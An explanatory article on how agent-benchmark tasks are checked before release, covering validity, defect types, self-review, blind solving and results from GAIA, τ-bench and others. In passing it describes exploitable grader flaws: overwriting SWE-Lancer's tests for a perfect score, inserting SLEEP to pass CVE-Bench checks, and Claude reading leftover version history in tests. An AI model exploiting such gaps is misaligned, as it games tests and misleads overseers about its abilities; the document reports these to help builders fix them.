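# How tasks in AI agent benchmarks are checked: self-review, independent solving, outside validation and pilot runs

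## What is a task in an agent benchmark, and how can it be defective?

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that works through a job in many steps. At each step it takes an action, such as running a command, editing a file or clicking through a web page, then looks at the result and chooses what to do next. An agent benchmark is a collection of such jobs, called tasks, and a way of deciding which of them an agent has done. The agent's score is the share of tasks it passes. Researchers and companies use these scores to compare models and track the field's progress.

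A fair number of tasks are faulty. The instruction may have two readings, a program the agent needs may be missing, or the tests may fail correct work. Benchmark builders therefore check their tasks in several rounds before release, checking different parts of the task in each round.

### The four parts of a task

The *instruction* is the text that tells the agent what to do. The *environment* is the computer the agent works on, usually an isolated virtual one, including its files, software and network access. The *reference solution* is the author's answer, program or patch, which the benchmark treats as correct (in coding benchmarks, it is called the gold patch). The *grader*, which may be a set of tests, a script, another model or a person, decides whether an attempt passes.

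In practice these parts are files in a directory. The *Overview* in the documentation for Harbor, a framework that runs agent benchmarks, lays out a task as a text file with the instruction and separate folders for the environment's build recipe, the solution and the tests. After the agent's attempt, a script in the tests folder produces a number, the reward. Harbor defines a task as an instruction, an environment and a test script, so the reference solution is optional. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends writing one for every task, because a known working answer that passes the grader proves that the task can be solved.

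The same guide separates what an agent reports from what it has done. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Many graders for agent tasks inspect that final state.

In an invented example, the task's instruction is "Sort the records in records.csv and save the result as sorted.csv." The environment is a Linux machine with Python and a file of 500 customer records, each with a name, a joining date and a balance. The author's reference solution is a short script that sorts the records by joining date, newest first. The grader compares the agent's file, line by line, with the script's output.

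A task is *ambiguous* if its instruction allows two or more reasonable readings and the grader accepts only some of them. Suppose two agents are told to sort customer records. One sorts them by name, from A to Z, and the other by joining date, newest first. Both have followed the instruction, but the first fails and the second passes because only the second guessed the order the task's author had in mind. Real benchmarks also contain ambiguous tasks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) illustrate defective instructions with a nearly identical case, where the prompt is to "sort the records" but the test accepts only descending order by a secondary key that the prompt leaves out.

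### Task validity and outcome validity

A pass should be evidence of an ability, and that inference has two links. The UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, which a research group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published in July 2025, treats them separately:

- *Task validity*: an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test.
- *Outcome validity*: the grader passes an attempt if and only if the attempt succeeds.

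Each "if and only if" can fail in two ways. Task validity fails when a capable agent cannot solve the task, or when an incapable one can, for instance because the environment contains the answer. Outcome validity fails when the grader rejects a correct attempt (a *false rejection*) or accepts an incorrect or incomplete one (a *false acceptance*).

The sorting task violates task validity, since an agent that sorts flawlessly may still fail. It also violates outcome validity if success is judged by the instruction, because the alphabetical file is then correct and the grader has made a false rejection. The rejection is correct only if success means matching what the task's author intended but didn't write. The instruction is the better standard because the agent has nothing else to go on. Anthropic also takes this view, saying that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task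 description and that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on an attempt.

The checklist turns the two conditions into questions that a builder can answer about a benchmark. Twenty questions cover outcome validity, grouped by type of grader, and 10 cover task validity. Another 13 cover how openly the builders report the benchmark's weaknesses. Some are simple to answer, such as whether someone has verified that each task is solvable. Others take real work, such as whether the builder has listed every state that a successful agent could leave a system in, which applies when the grader inspects the system's final state.

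The group then applied the checklist to ten open-source agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The errors ran in both directions:

- τ-bench tests customer-service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks nobody can fulfil the request, and the grader checks only that the database has stayed the same. An agent that does nothing at all scores 38% on that part of the benchmark.
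- SWE-Lancer tests software engineering. Its builders kept the tests in a password-protected archive, but anyone could overwrite the contents without the password. An agent that swapped in a trivial test would score 100% with none of the work done.
- OSWorld has agents operate a desktop computer. Websites had changed since its release and 13 of its 46 browser tasks no longer worked, which lowered the measured performance of one leading open-source agent on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

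The first two figures measure how much an agent could gain by exploiting the flaw, and the score of an agent that doesn't exploit it may be inflated only a little. The OSWorld figure measures how much a real agent lost. All three figures describe the benchmarks as they were in 2025, and at least OSWorld has since had a corrected edition.

The group also tried the checklist on CVE-Bench, its own benchmark of attacks on web applications with known security holes. Some tasks call for a time-based SQL injection. The attacker adds a command to a database query so that the database pauses if a guess about its contents is right, then measures the delay. The grader checked the database log for the pause command, SLEEP. But a command can appear in the log without the database executing it, so an agent could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query. This flaw alone inflated measured performance by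 32.5%.

A second flaw was in the environment. In another type of attack, the agent has to trick the web application into contacting a forbidden server, and the grader checked whether anything had contacted that server. The agent was on the same network, so it could contact the server itself. The builders became suspicious when agents passed this attack consistently in trial runs. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, the team's account of the repairs, reports that the server now accepts traffic only from the web application. The change affected three tasks and cut agents' success rates by up to 10%.

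### Defects by the part they sit in

Validity describes what has gone wrong with the measurement, but for repairs it is more useful to know which part of the task to change. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool that uses AI models to audit benchmarks, and a taxonomy of defects with four categories, one for each part of a task, and 14 subcategories. The effect on verdicts mostly depends on which part is defective, though the link is less clear-cut for the reference solution and the grader.

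| Part | Defects in the taxonomy | A version in the sorting task | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Missing requirements; contradictions with another part; a job that is impossible as written | No sort order | False rejection |
| Environment | Missing or conflicting software; wrong file paths; lack of time, network access or other resources | records.csv is not on the machine | Every attempt fails |
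| Reference solution | Wrong method; wrong data; wrong output format | The script sorts dates as text, so 9 March counts as later than 10 March | False rejection and false acceptance |
| Grader | Bias towards one implementation; a check for something the instruction doesn't ask for; gaps in the accepted formats; wrong tolerances; no allowance for randomness | The test only counts the lines, or insists on a final line break | Either, depending on whether the grader is too loose or too strict |

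A task's instruction can conflict with its reference solution or grader. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks from the sciences, the instruction named one data file but the reference solution read another, so an agent that followed the instruction analysed the wrong data and failed. Such defects seldom lead to false acceptances, because the agent must still produce the one result the grader accepts, but they can reward the wrong agents. Anthropic describes several tasks at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which agents were told to optimise to a stated score but had to exceed it to pass. Models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

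Fixing one defect in a task may leave another. Adding "by joining date, newest first" to the sorting task still allows two customers who joined on the same day to appear in either order, but the line-by-line comparison accepts only one. BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, has a similar problem in a question about the country with the smallest population. One reasonable query returns every country tied for last place, and another returns just one of them. Tu and colleagues count two defects if someone could fix one problem while the other remained.

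A broken environment usually produces an *unsolvable task*, one that no competent solver can pass with the information and environment provided. An OSWorld task about the battery percentage was impossible because the virtual machine had no battery data to read. Failing an attempt at such a task tells us nothing about the agent, but it is not a false rejection, because there was no correct attempt to reject.

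*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates grader errors from broken tasks in an audit of 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. In 16 of the runs, the agent had done the task but the grader rejected the result. In one of these, the agent had correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book. In 7 more runs, the task itself was broken. The failing score was therefore wrong as a judgment of the agent in 23 runs, or 15.3% of the sample. Because the sample held only failures, the audit could not detect runs that were wrongly scored as successes.

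Environments can also help an agent too much. Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the version history left over from earlier attempts. BenchGuard's three environment subcategories cover obstacles but not leaks like this one. The UIUC Kang Lab does cover leaks, asking whether builders clear all leftover data between runs and keep the agent away from the correct answers. A leak lets an agent pass without the ability the task is meant to test. The agent's work may still be correct, in which case the grader has made no mistake and the problem is the task's validity.

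**Reference solution.** When the grader compares an attempt with the output of a faulty reference solution, it rejects agents that get the answer right and accepts any that repeat the author's mistake. In BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, one reference program wrongly counted the gene FAM138A as protein-coding. Often, though, the reference solution is defensible but relies on a choice the instruction doesn't explain. Another BixBench program left out two samples that the instruction did not mention, so an agent that analysed all the data would reach a different result. Tu and colleagues classify such doubtful cases as instruction defects, and count the reference solution as defective only when it is wrong under every reading of the request. By that rule the sorting task has an instruction defect, because newest-first is a reasonable order.

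**Grader.** Strict graders cause many false rejections. One ScienceAgentBench task asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters, but the evaluation script searched the list for ordinary drug names. In CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Such a task is an *edge case*, meaning that its result depends on something other than the ability being tested, in this case a rounding rule. Anthropic reports that the CORE-Bench score of its model Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed the grader, clarified ambiguous tasks and gave the model a less restrictive agent program, so not all of the rise is due to the grader.

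Graders can also be too loose and accept wrong answers. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, has a question about the total time for a walk followed by a drive. The correct answer is 63 minutes. An agent gave two durations that add up to 53, and the language model used as the grader accepted them. These mistakes are probably harder to notice than wrongly rejected answers, because people are more likely to check an attempt after a surprising failure than after a pass.

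People can know all the facts about a grade and still disagree about whether it is right. In a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the task's author had planned for, and the grader failed it. Anthropic considers the model's solution better than the planned one, but an airline might well agree with the failing grade.

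### Why agent tasks are harder to check than questions

A question-and-answer item has two parts, the question and the answer key, and a reviewer who knows the subject can usually judge both by reading them. An agent task has four parts, so six pairs have to agree, and a reviewer who reads each part on its own may find nothing wrong. In the sorting task, the instruction is in plain English, the machine works, the script sorts without a bug and the test compares two files accurately, but the test doesn't match the instruction.

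Tu and colleagues centre their method on the idea that a task's correctness depends on how its parts interact, so an auditor has to read them side by side. *AgentSuite*, a 2026 conference paper with its own auditing pipeline, likewise traces many benchmark errors to mismatches between the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer and the scoring rules.

Much of the added difficulty comes from the environment. When Wang and colleagues had an AI auditor examine 168 benchmarks, it found almost no environment defects in question-and-answer items and noticeably more in tasks that need a complex running system. A task can also become defective after release. The OSWorld browser tasks matched their websites at release but later stopped matching them, even though the benchmark had not changed. Some mismatches appear only when a program runs. For example, a reviewer may not see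 that a comparison is too strict until the grader rejects a correct file because its lines are in a different order.

In the same audit, medical and safety benchmarks had a larger share of tasks with major problems than agent benchmarks did. Unclear questions and wrong answer keys are common even in tasks that have no environment.

### The four rounds of checking

Builders divide the checking among people and models that know different amounts about the task. In *self-review*, the author checks the task against a list of criteria and runs the reference solution through the grader. In *independent cross-solving*, another person or a model solves the task without seeing the reference solution, and the builders compare the results. In *external validation*, reviewers who neither wrote nor edited the task examine it. Human annotators did such a review to produce SWE-bench Verified, a widely used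 set of software-repair tasks. In a *pilot run*, AI models attempt the draft benchmark, and the builders use the results to find faulty tasks or set the difficulty. These four checks take place before release, while a *later audit* reviews the published tasks. The *residual defect rate* is the share of released tasks that are still defective after all the checks.

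## What can authors find by checking their own tasks?

Self-review combines reading the task with running the grader on a few attempts that should clearly pass or fail. Running the grader is a good way to find out whether it is too loose or gives different results from one run to the next, but it rarely reveals gaps in the instruction. Authors have to find those by reading, and they are poorly placed to notice what they have left out.

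### Reading the task against a list

Tu and colleagues wrote their taxonomy of defects for AI auditors, but an author can turn it into a list of questions for checking their own tasks. The last question is whether someone could solve the task from the instruction and the environment alone.

No instruction can mention everything, so Tu and colleagues ask of each missing detail whether an agent could discover it while working. The instruction can omit column names, since the agent can read them in the file, but it has to state a choice of statistical method that otherwise exists only in the author's program. One BixBench task asked for a comparison of gene activity in disease and control samples, and the reference program also adjusted for sex. An agent might think of that adjustment, but it couldn't know that the author had made it.

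The author then traces every test to a sentence in the instruction. If no sentence supports a test, an agent can follow the instruction exactly and still fail. Tracing each requirement to a test also reveals requirements that the grader never checks. For example, if the instruction asks for a chart and a table but the tests open only the table, an agent can skip the chart and pass.

### Running the grader on known attempts

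*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that authors can copy for the runs. Veritas is a system that writes graders for tasks that lack them. To measure how good its graders were, the team compared their verdicts with those of the official graders in existing benchmarks, so it first had to find out which official verdicts to trust. For each task, it built a set of attempts and ran the official grader on all of them.

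The reference solution must pass the task's grader. If it fails, the environment may lack a program the solution needs, the solution may have a bug, or the grader may be rejecting correct work, and the author has to find out which.

An empty attempt, in which the agent does nothing, must fail. If it passes, the grader is checking for something that was already true before the agent started. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) build tasks, mainly for training, in which an agent gets sample inputs and outputs from a scientific program and must write a program that behaves the same way. Besides the empty attempt, they test three strategies that only copy outputs from the samples. One of these uses the hidden correct answers to pick the closest sample output. If that strategy fails, no agent can pass by copying a sample output.

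The grader must also fail a damaged copy of the reference solution, in which the author has left out one step or changed one value slightly. This is a harder test of the grader than an empty attempt, because most of the work is still right. The grader must also pass a harmless variant, such as the reference solution with one extra lookup that changes nothing. If it rejects the variant, it is too strict.

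An author can test a set of attempts by removing one check from the grader and grading the attempts again. At least one verdict must change. If none does, the author still doesn't know whether that check works. Either the check is redundant, or the set needs an attempt that only this check would catch.

Finally, repeated runs must give the same verdict. Zhang and colleagues run everything three times. A verdict that differs between runs points to an edge case, such as a time limit that the solution only just meets, or to some randomness in the grader.

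When a verdict is unexpected, a person decides whether the attempt or the grader is at fault. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, the team damaged the reference solutions in generic ways, such as cutting off the last quarter of the script, raising the first number in an output file by 10% or deleting a record. The official tests accepted 44 of the 133 damaged versions. Of those 44, 34 still met every requirement of the task, in some cases because the cut had removed only a line that printed a message. The other ten broke a requirement that the tests don't cover.

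### How many tasks fail

Software can do most of this work, and builders who run such checks before release throw a good deal away. Li and colleagues rejected about 20% of their candidate programs because they crashed, gave different outputs on a second run, barely responded to changes in their inputs, or let a copying strategy pass. Zhang and colleagues examined benchmarks that were already public:

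| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Tasks that failed a check |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 146 | 24 accepted the database that an empty attempt leaves; 33 others accepted a damaged reference |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 106 | 36 gave full marks to an incomplete reference |
| Agents' Last Exam (specialist work) | 82 | 27 accepted a wrong attempt or rejected a correct one |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command line) | 33 | 6 accepted a damaged reference |
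| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research) | 39 | 3 accepted a damaged reference |
| MCP-Atlas (tool use) | 500 | 72 gave two verdicts on the same answer; 47 rejected a correct paraphrase |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 140 | 2 changed their verdict between runs |

The 24 τ²-bench tasks have the same flaw as in τ-bench. All are airline tasks in which the right response leaves the database unchanged, and in 23 of them the grader checks only the database, so an empty attempt gets full marks. In the 33 other tasks, the grader caught on average 53% of the damaged references, so an agent that skips one required step in one of these tasks has roughly an even chance of passing.

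DeepSWE's result is more surprising, because its builders wrote each task's tests by hand to accept any program that works, and Zhang and colleagues consider its graders the strongest they examined. The team removed one block of code changes at a time from the reference solution, and in 36 tasks at least one of the incomplete versions still got full marks. For Agents' Last Exam, an AI model searched each grader's code for weak points, and the team counted only the defects that an actual run confirmed. One grader for a data-processing task compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks to an attempt that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer".

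These counts can't be used to rank the benchmarks, because the team tested some much more thoroughly than others. For SWE-bench Verified, it used at most one damaged reference solution per task, with a single line missing, while for DeepSWE it used a separate one for every block of changes. The Terminal-Bench figure also leaves out half of the 66 tasks the team started with, because the reference solution didn't pass on the team's machines for 32 of them and the environment didn't build for one more. Zhang and colleagues attributed these failures to their own set-up and didn't count them as defects. Authors who run a task only on the computer where they wrote it may never learn that it fails elsewhere.

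Outside MCP-Atlas, where an AI model does the grading, most of the failures are false acceptances. That may be partly because a script can break a correct solution in dozens of ways, while it takes imagination to devise a correct solution that differs meaningfully from the author's. The harmless variants for τ²-bench were mild, and no task's grader rejected any of them. Zhang and colleagues say that a trustworthy grader must pass their checks, but that passing isn't sufficient because it shows only that the grader can sort the attempts they built.

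### The sorting task passes every check

The task with the customer records has no stated sort order, and yet it gets through all of this:

- The reference script sorts by joining date, newest first. Its output matches the expected file, so it passes.
- An empty attempt leaves no sorted.csv, so it fails. An unsorted copy of records.csv fails as well.
- A version with two rows swapped or one record missing fails.
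- The grader makes a single check, the line-by-line comparison. Without it even the empty attempt would pass, so removing it changes a verdict.
- Python's sort keeps customers who joined on the same day in their original order, so every run produces the same file and the same verdict.

A harmless variant, such as a different program that writes the same file, also passes. But an agent that sorts the customers by name will still fail. The author's runs don't reveal this, because the author adapts every attempt from the reference solution and never needs the instruction. The runs show that the solution and the grader are consistent, which is to be expected when the same person wrote both with the same order in mind. The author might even try an alphabetical file as a damaged reference, see the grader reject it and count that as a success.

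Tracing the tests should catch the problem, because the grader requires the newest customers first and the instruction doesn't specify sorting by date. But an author who has always thought of these records as a list by date may miss it, because "Sort the records" seems to them to cover the test.

### Why authors miss what they left unsaid

Tu and colleagues suggest that two psychological effects, the curse of knowledge and solution fixation, lead to such oversights. This is their interpretation of the defects they found, and the evidence for both effects comes from people doing other activities.

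The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of ignoring what you know when you predict what someone else will think. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, measured it with company earnings. First, 51 business students read reports on eight real companies, with figures up to 1979, and predicted each company's earnings for 1980. Other students then read the same reports with the true 1980 earnings filled in, and had to guess the first group's average prediction. They earned money for guesses within 10% of it. The first group had not seen the true earnings, so the best strategy was to ignore them. The researchers described each guess with a simple formula:

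guess = *w* × true earnings + (1 − *w*) × first group's average prediction

The value of *w* is 0 for someone who ignores the true earnings completely and 1 for someone who assumes that everybody knows them. If the first group predicted $2 on average and the true earnings were $3, a guess of $2.50 would mean a *w* of 0.5. The guesses fell between the two extremes, biased towards the true earnings, which the first group had never seen. People who had not seen the true earnings guessed the first group's average without this bias.

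Paying people didn't remove the bias. Telling them the right answer after each guess made no difference, but that group had only 13 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The bias shrank by about half when the students instead traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions. These results suggest that it isn't enough for benchmark authors to try hard to imagine an uninformed reader.

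A better-known demonstration more closely resembles writing instructions. Temple Law's *Brain Lessons* recounts how Elizabeth Newton, then a graduate student at Stanford, had people tap the rhythm of a famous song on a table while a listener tried to name it. The tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, expected the listeners to name half of the songs. The listeners heard only knocking and named 3 out of 120.

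Solution fixation can make it hard to think of answers other than one already seen. David Jansson and Steven Smith documented it in 1991 in experiments with engineering students and practising engineers. *Design fixation a cognitive model* reports that participants had to produce as many designs as they could for objects such as a bicycle rack or a device that lets blind cooks measure quantities. One group also received a drawing of a possible solution, supposedly to show the required format. This group tended to repeat the drawing's features, including deliberate flaws, even when told to avoid them. A benchmark author knows one solution in far more detail, having written it. The curse of knowledge would explain why the author leaves the sort order out of the instruction, and fixation would explain why the author doesn't think of an alphabetical list when looking for other correct answers.

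The corrections experts later made to BixBench fit this account. They revised 17 of the 50 tasks they reviewed, and Tu and colleagues break the revisions down into 24 defects. In 21 of these, the instruction lacked something a solver needed. For example, one instruction didn't give the number of components to use in an analysis, where the reference program used 100. The count of 21 may be a little high, because Tu and colleagues attribute doubtful cases to the instruction.

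Two of the ScienceAgentBench defects, the wrong file name and the drug names checked in place of SMILES strings, are harder to explain by the author's state of mind alone. The benchmark's creators and nine subject experts had reviewed it over several rounds without noticing either mismatch. The creators confirmed both after Tu and colleagues pointed them out.

Running the reference solution would not have exposed the wrong file name, because the solution opens the file its author meant. In the drug task, running the solution would expose the mismatch only if it writes SMILES strings, which fail the test. If it writes drug names, it passes, and the author would have to compare the solution with the instruction to find the problem. A short script could make that comparison for file names by listing every file the solution opens and searching the instruction for each name.

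The other reviewers may have missed them because they read each part separately, or because seeing the reference solution gave them the curse of knowledge. The students in the earnings experiment hadn't written the reports they read, yet a single extra number was enough to bias them. A reviewer who reads the solution before the instruction is in the same position, which is a good reason to have someone [solve the task without seeing the answer](#).

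### What accuracy figures can prove

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much each round of checking improved their benchmark, *C³-Bench*, which tests how agents handle up to four related requests in a row using software tools. Language models drafted the data, and five researchers corrected it. Each researcher first checked individual requests for factual accuracy, natural language and a suitable choice of tools, and then checked whole conversations for coherence. Next, pairs of researchers reviewed each other's work, and a senior expert did the final check.

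| Stage | Accuracy afterwards | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Draft by language models | 62% | |
| Self-check of single requests | 78% | 42% |
| Self-check of whole conversations | 86% | 36% |
| Cross-check in pairs | 94% | 57% |
| Senior expert | 100% | 100% |

On these figures, the two self-checks removed 24 of the 38 percentage points of error, more than the later stages combined. They came first, when the easy errors were still there to find. The researchers were also correcting a model's drafts, which is probably easier than finding errors in your own work.

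The 100% is the least reliable figure in the table. Reporting that 62% of the drafts were accurate requires knowing which ones were right. If the standard is the version the senior expert finally approved, the last stage reaches 100% by definition. Any error the expert missed would then count as correct at every stage, so all five figures could be too high. In the main text, Yu and colleagues write "nearly 100%" rather than 100%.

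The expert also reviewed only the entries that the pairs disagreed about and a random 10% of those they had approved. When both researchers in a pair overlook the same missing detail, they approve the entry. If ten approved entries were defective, a 10% sample would miss all ten about a third of the time. Even when the sample includes a defective entry, the expert still has to notice what two colleagues missed.

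## What does it show when someone else solves the task without seeing the answer?

Someone who solves a task without seeing the answer has the same instruction and environment as the agent, and doesn't know what the author had in mind. If they get the author's result, the task can be solved and at least one outsider understood it as intended. If they get a different result, either one of the two made a mistake or the instruction can be read in more than one way, and the builders learn about it before a model loses points.

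### How the round works

The solver must be skilled enough to do the task and must not have helped write it. They get the instruction and the environment but not the solution or the tests, so in a directory like Harbor's, the builders withhold those folders. File names and metadata can also reveal answers. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) checked both for hints when they prepared 191 tasks involving documents, images and audio for *Beyond Task Success*.

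The solver shouldn't be able to consult the task's author, because the agent can't. A question such as "Sort by what?" shows that the instruction is incomplete. The solver writes the question down, makes a choice and carries on. The builders also set a time limit in advance, so that they know how much effort went into a task before the solver gave up.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, shows what to record. One question asks how many patients enrolled in a 2018 clinical trial on acne. The question's author recorded the answer (90), the eight steps taken, the one tool used (a web browser) and the time (eight minutes). The second person's form has their own answer, whether it matches, and the cause of any mismatch. It would also be useful to include a space for doubts, because a matching answer doesn't show whether the solver guessed.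 If a solver happens to sort the customer records by joining date, newest first, their answer will match the author's exactly, and only a note such as "could also be by name" would reveal that the task is ambiguous.

The builders then compare the solver's result with the reference solution and run the solver's attempt through the grader. These checks are nearly the same for a question with a one-word answer, but they can differ for an agent task. If the grader fails correct work, the builders have found a false rejection. Blind solving helps find these errors because the solver may reach a correct solution that the task's author would have found hard to invent.

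*ARE* (2025) describes a full round of independent solving for Gaia2, a benchmark of 800 tasks in simulated phone apps. Annotator A writes the instruction and a solution. Annotator B sees only the instruction, works out a separate solution, and may reword the instruction if it is ambiguous. Annotator C does the same without seeing either earlier solution. Annotator D looks at all three and, if they are inconsistent, rejects the task or makes small edits to the best version of the instruction. Ruling out other readings can take a lot of wording. In one finished task, the agent must find the city where most of the user's friends live. The instruction defines a friend as any contact with at least one one-to-one chat and specifies which city to return if there is a tie.

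A reworded task needs a new solver because the earlier ones already know where the trap was. Some builders automate this step. *Bathys* (2026) describes a system that uses AI agents to write search questions. The system rechecks each repaired question against all of its criteria and discards any that still fail after a set number of repairs.

### Why the answer has to stay hidden

A reviewer who can see the reference solution only has to check whether the author's result follows from the instruction. It usually does, since newest-first is a reasonable way to sort records. The reviewer may never consider whether another result would follow just as well. The experiments on the curse of knowledge and design fixation suggest that people find it hard to think of alternatives once they have seen an answer.

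Reviewers who see the answer still find a lot. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, had 44 annotators write factual questions whose answers are lists, such as the songs nominated for an award over a certain period. A second annotator then validated each finished pair of question and answer, which is a different job from answering the question afresh. Of 10,032 drafts, the second annotators passed 3,957 (39%) without changes. Another 5,088 (51%) needed corrections, and the team discarded 987 (10%) because they needed too much rework. The most common problems were:

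| Problem | Times flagged |
|---|---|
| Typing or grammar mistake | 3,565 |
| Vague question | 2,502 |
| Fault in the details under a list item | 1,020 |
| Inaccurate data | 768 |
| Missing list items | 532 |

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran class vague phrasing, like typing mistakes, as a surface-level issue, but it is more serious in a benchmark because it can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If no draft was flagged as vague more than once, a quarter of the drafts were vague. The second annotators caught these but probably missed others, since a later audit found errors in 1.7% of a sample of the released questions, mostly because of ambiguous wording.

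A grader that works from the reference can also treat it as the only correct answer. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes a method for building coding benchmarks from code changes that developers had already made. Three engineers reviewed 58 of the grader's verdicts on a sample of 30 tasks and judged 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader had rejected an agent's attempt for missing details, such as the priorities of certain items, that were in the developers' change but not in the task description. The engineers were reviewing agents' attempts rather than solving the tasks blind, but an unstated requirement is much easier to notice when a reasonable attempt has missed it.

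Checking an answer against its source is usually quicker than finding the answer, and it catches factual errors that a blind solver might repeat. Builders therefore have good reason to use both source checks and blind attempts, but the blind attempt has to come first because a solver can't disregard an answer they have already seen. One of the agents in *Bathys* attempts the question and searches for rival answers before it opens the reference answer and the supporting evidence.

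### What happened to GAIA's 623 drafts

GAIA is the clearest early example of the round because Mialon and colleagues published the results. Each question has a single short answer, and finding it takes several steps, often on the web. Two new people answered each of the 623 drafts:

- On 55% of the drafts, both matched the author's answer.
- On 27%, one matched and the other didn't.
- On 18%, neither matched.

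The team counted a draft as valid if both solvers matched the author's answer, or if one matched and the other had made a mistake. By this rule, 68% of the drafts were valid as written. This implies that when only one solver matched, the cause was a solver's mistake in about half of the cases (13 of the 27 percentage points) and a problem with the question in the rest.

The team repaired or removed the remaining 32% of drafts. Mialon and colleagues write that disputed questions generally needed only a simple fix, but the totals suggest that many were removed instead. GAIA has 466 questions, 157 fewer than the 623 drafts. If the team kept all of the roughly 424 valid drafts and added no questions from elsewhere, it repaired only about 42 of the other 199.

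The questions have three levels of difficulty. Level 1 questions require up to about five steps and at most one tool, while level 3 questions can require any number of steps and tools.

| Level | Drafts valid as written | Solvers' answers correct (valid questions only) | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 94% | 6.8 minutes |
| 2 | 68% | 92% | 10.5 minutes |
| 3 | 47% | 87% | 17.7 minutes |
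| All | 68% | 92% | |

More than half of the hardest drafts were not valid as written. Each extra step in a question can add an ambiguity, for example by naming a web page but not which version of it. Solvers' mistakes probably explain only a small part of the drop. At level 3 they got 13% of the valid questions wrong, so if their mistakes were independent, both solvers would fail on the same valid question less than 2% of the time. The true figure may be higher, because people tend to find the same questions hard.

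The rule for validity also affects the 92%, which became GAIA's human score. If both solvers get a sound question wrong, it counts as invalid and is left out of the score. Every remaining question has at least one correct solver, so the score could not have been below 50%. The human score is therefore somewhat too high, though probably not by much at the easier levels.

GPT-4 with plugins scored 15% on GAIA in 2023. The top entry on the GAIA leaderboard, dated 3 June 2026, combines several models and scores 93.36% on the 300 questions whose answers are private. By level, it scores 97.85%, 91.82% and 87.76%, about the same as the human solvers or slightly better. The organisers have closed the leaderboard for the other questions, whose answers are public, because it was no longer informative.

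At scores this high, even a few defective questions account for a large part of the remaining failures. Users of Hugging Face, the site that hosts the questions, have started at least four discussions about reference answers they believe are wrong. These complaints are unconfirmed, and some users may have misread the question. But Mialon and colleagues expected the two solvers to miss some ambiguities.

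Each question took an estimated two hours of paid time, including the writing, both solvers' work and any repairs. This was affordable because the questions are short.

### What a matching answer leaves untested

An ambiguous task passes the round if every solver happens to read it as the author did. When a share *p* of all readers would choose the author's reading, the chance that *k* independent solvers all choose it, and so nobody notices the ambiguity, is *p* to the power *k*. If half of all readers would sort the customer records by date, newest first, as the author intended, two solvers miss the problem a quarter of the time. If the ambiguity is subtler and *p* is 80%, two solvers miss it 64% of the time, three miss it 51% of the time, and ten miss it about 11% of the time.

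Solvers and authors tend to have similar backgrounds, which makes them more likely to make the same mistake. GAIA's question writers and solvers were all based in the United States. If a question mentioned the date 3/4, nearly all of them would read it as 4 March, while most Europeans would read it as 3 April. Solvers and authors can also rely on the same source. In ListQA, the second annotators looked for missing items in the same Wikipedia table that the author had used, so if the table was incomplete, neither would notice. Liu and colleagues guard against such shared mistakes. Three experts solved each of their 191 tasks before comparing notes, but reviewers still traced each finding to a particular page, cell or stretch of audio before accepting it. They could also accept a finding that only one expert had made.

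Blind solving is also a poor test for false acceptance. Solvers try to do the task correctly, so a pass shows that the grader accepts at least one good attempt, not that it rejects bad ones. The loose WebArena grader that accepted 53 minutes when the answer was 63 would also have accepted a correct answer from any human solver. Builders can get some evidence of false acceptance by keeping solvers' wrong attempts and running the grader on them. If the grader passes one, it has a gap that a generic damaged copy of the reference might not reveal.

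Solving a task properly tests the environment only if the solver works in the same one as the agent. A person with an ordinary browser can open pages that a website's owner has closed to automated visitors. GAIA's instructions to question writers include a separate check for this, which the team added after the work had started. The Gaia2 annotators worked in the benchmark's own simulated apps, but through a graphical interface that the agents don't use. Some broken tasks still got through, and the builders found them only by looking at models' success rates.

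### Tasks that a second person cannot finish

Independent solving is used differently when a benchmark's questions are meant to be very hard for people. BrowseComp, from OpenAI, has 1,266 questions whose answers are easy to verify but hard to find. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that the question writers made sure another person could not answer each question correctly within ten minutes. A quick match with the writer's answer is therefore a reason to reject a BrowseComp question, whereas a match in GAIA is a reason to keep it.

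More time helps only to a point. In OpenAI's human trial of BrowseComp, people solved 29.2% of the questions. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a later benchmark of the same kind, screened its annotators with ten BrowseComp questions. They had to search for at least two hours before giving up on a question, and needed only two correct answers to pass. The unsolved questions may all be sound but take longer, or some may be impossible to answer. A person who gives up produces no answer to compare with the question writer's, so the trial doesn't check the reference answers for most of the benchmark.

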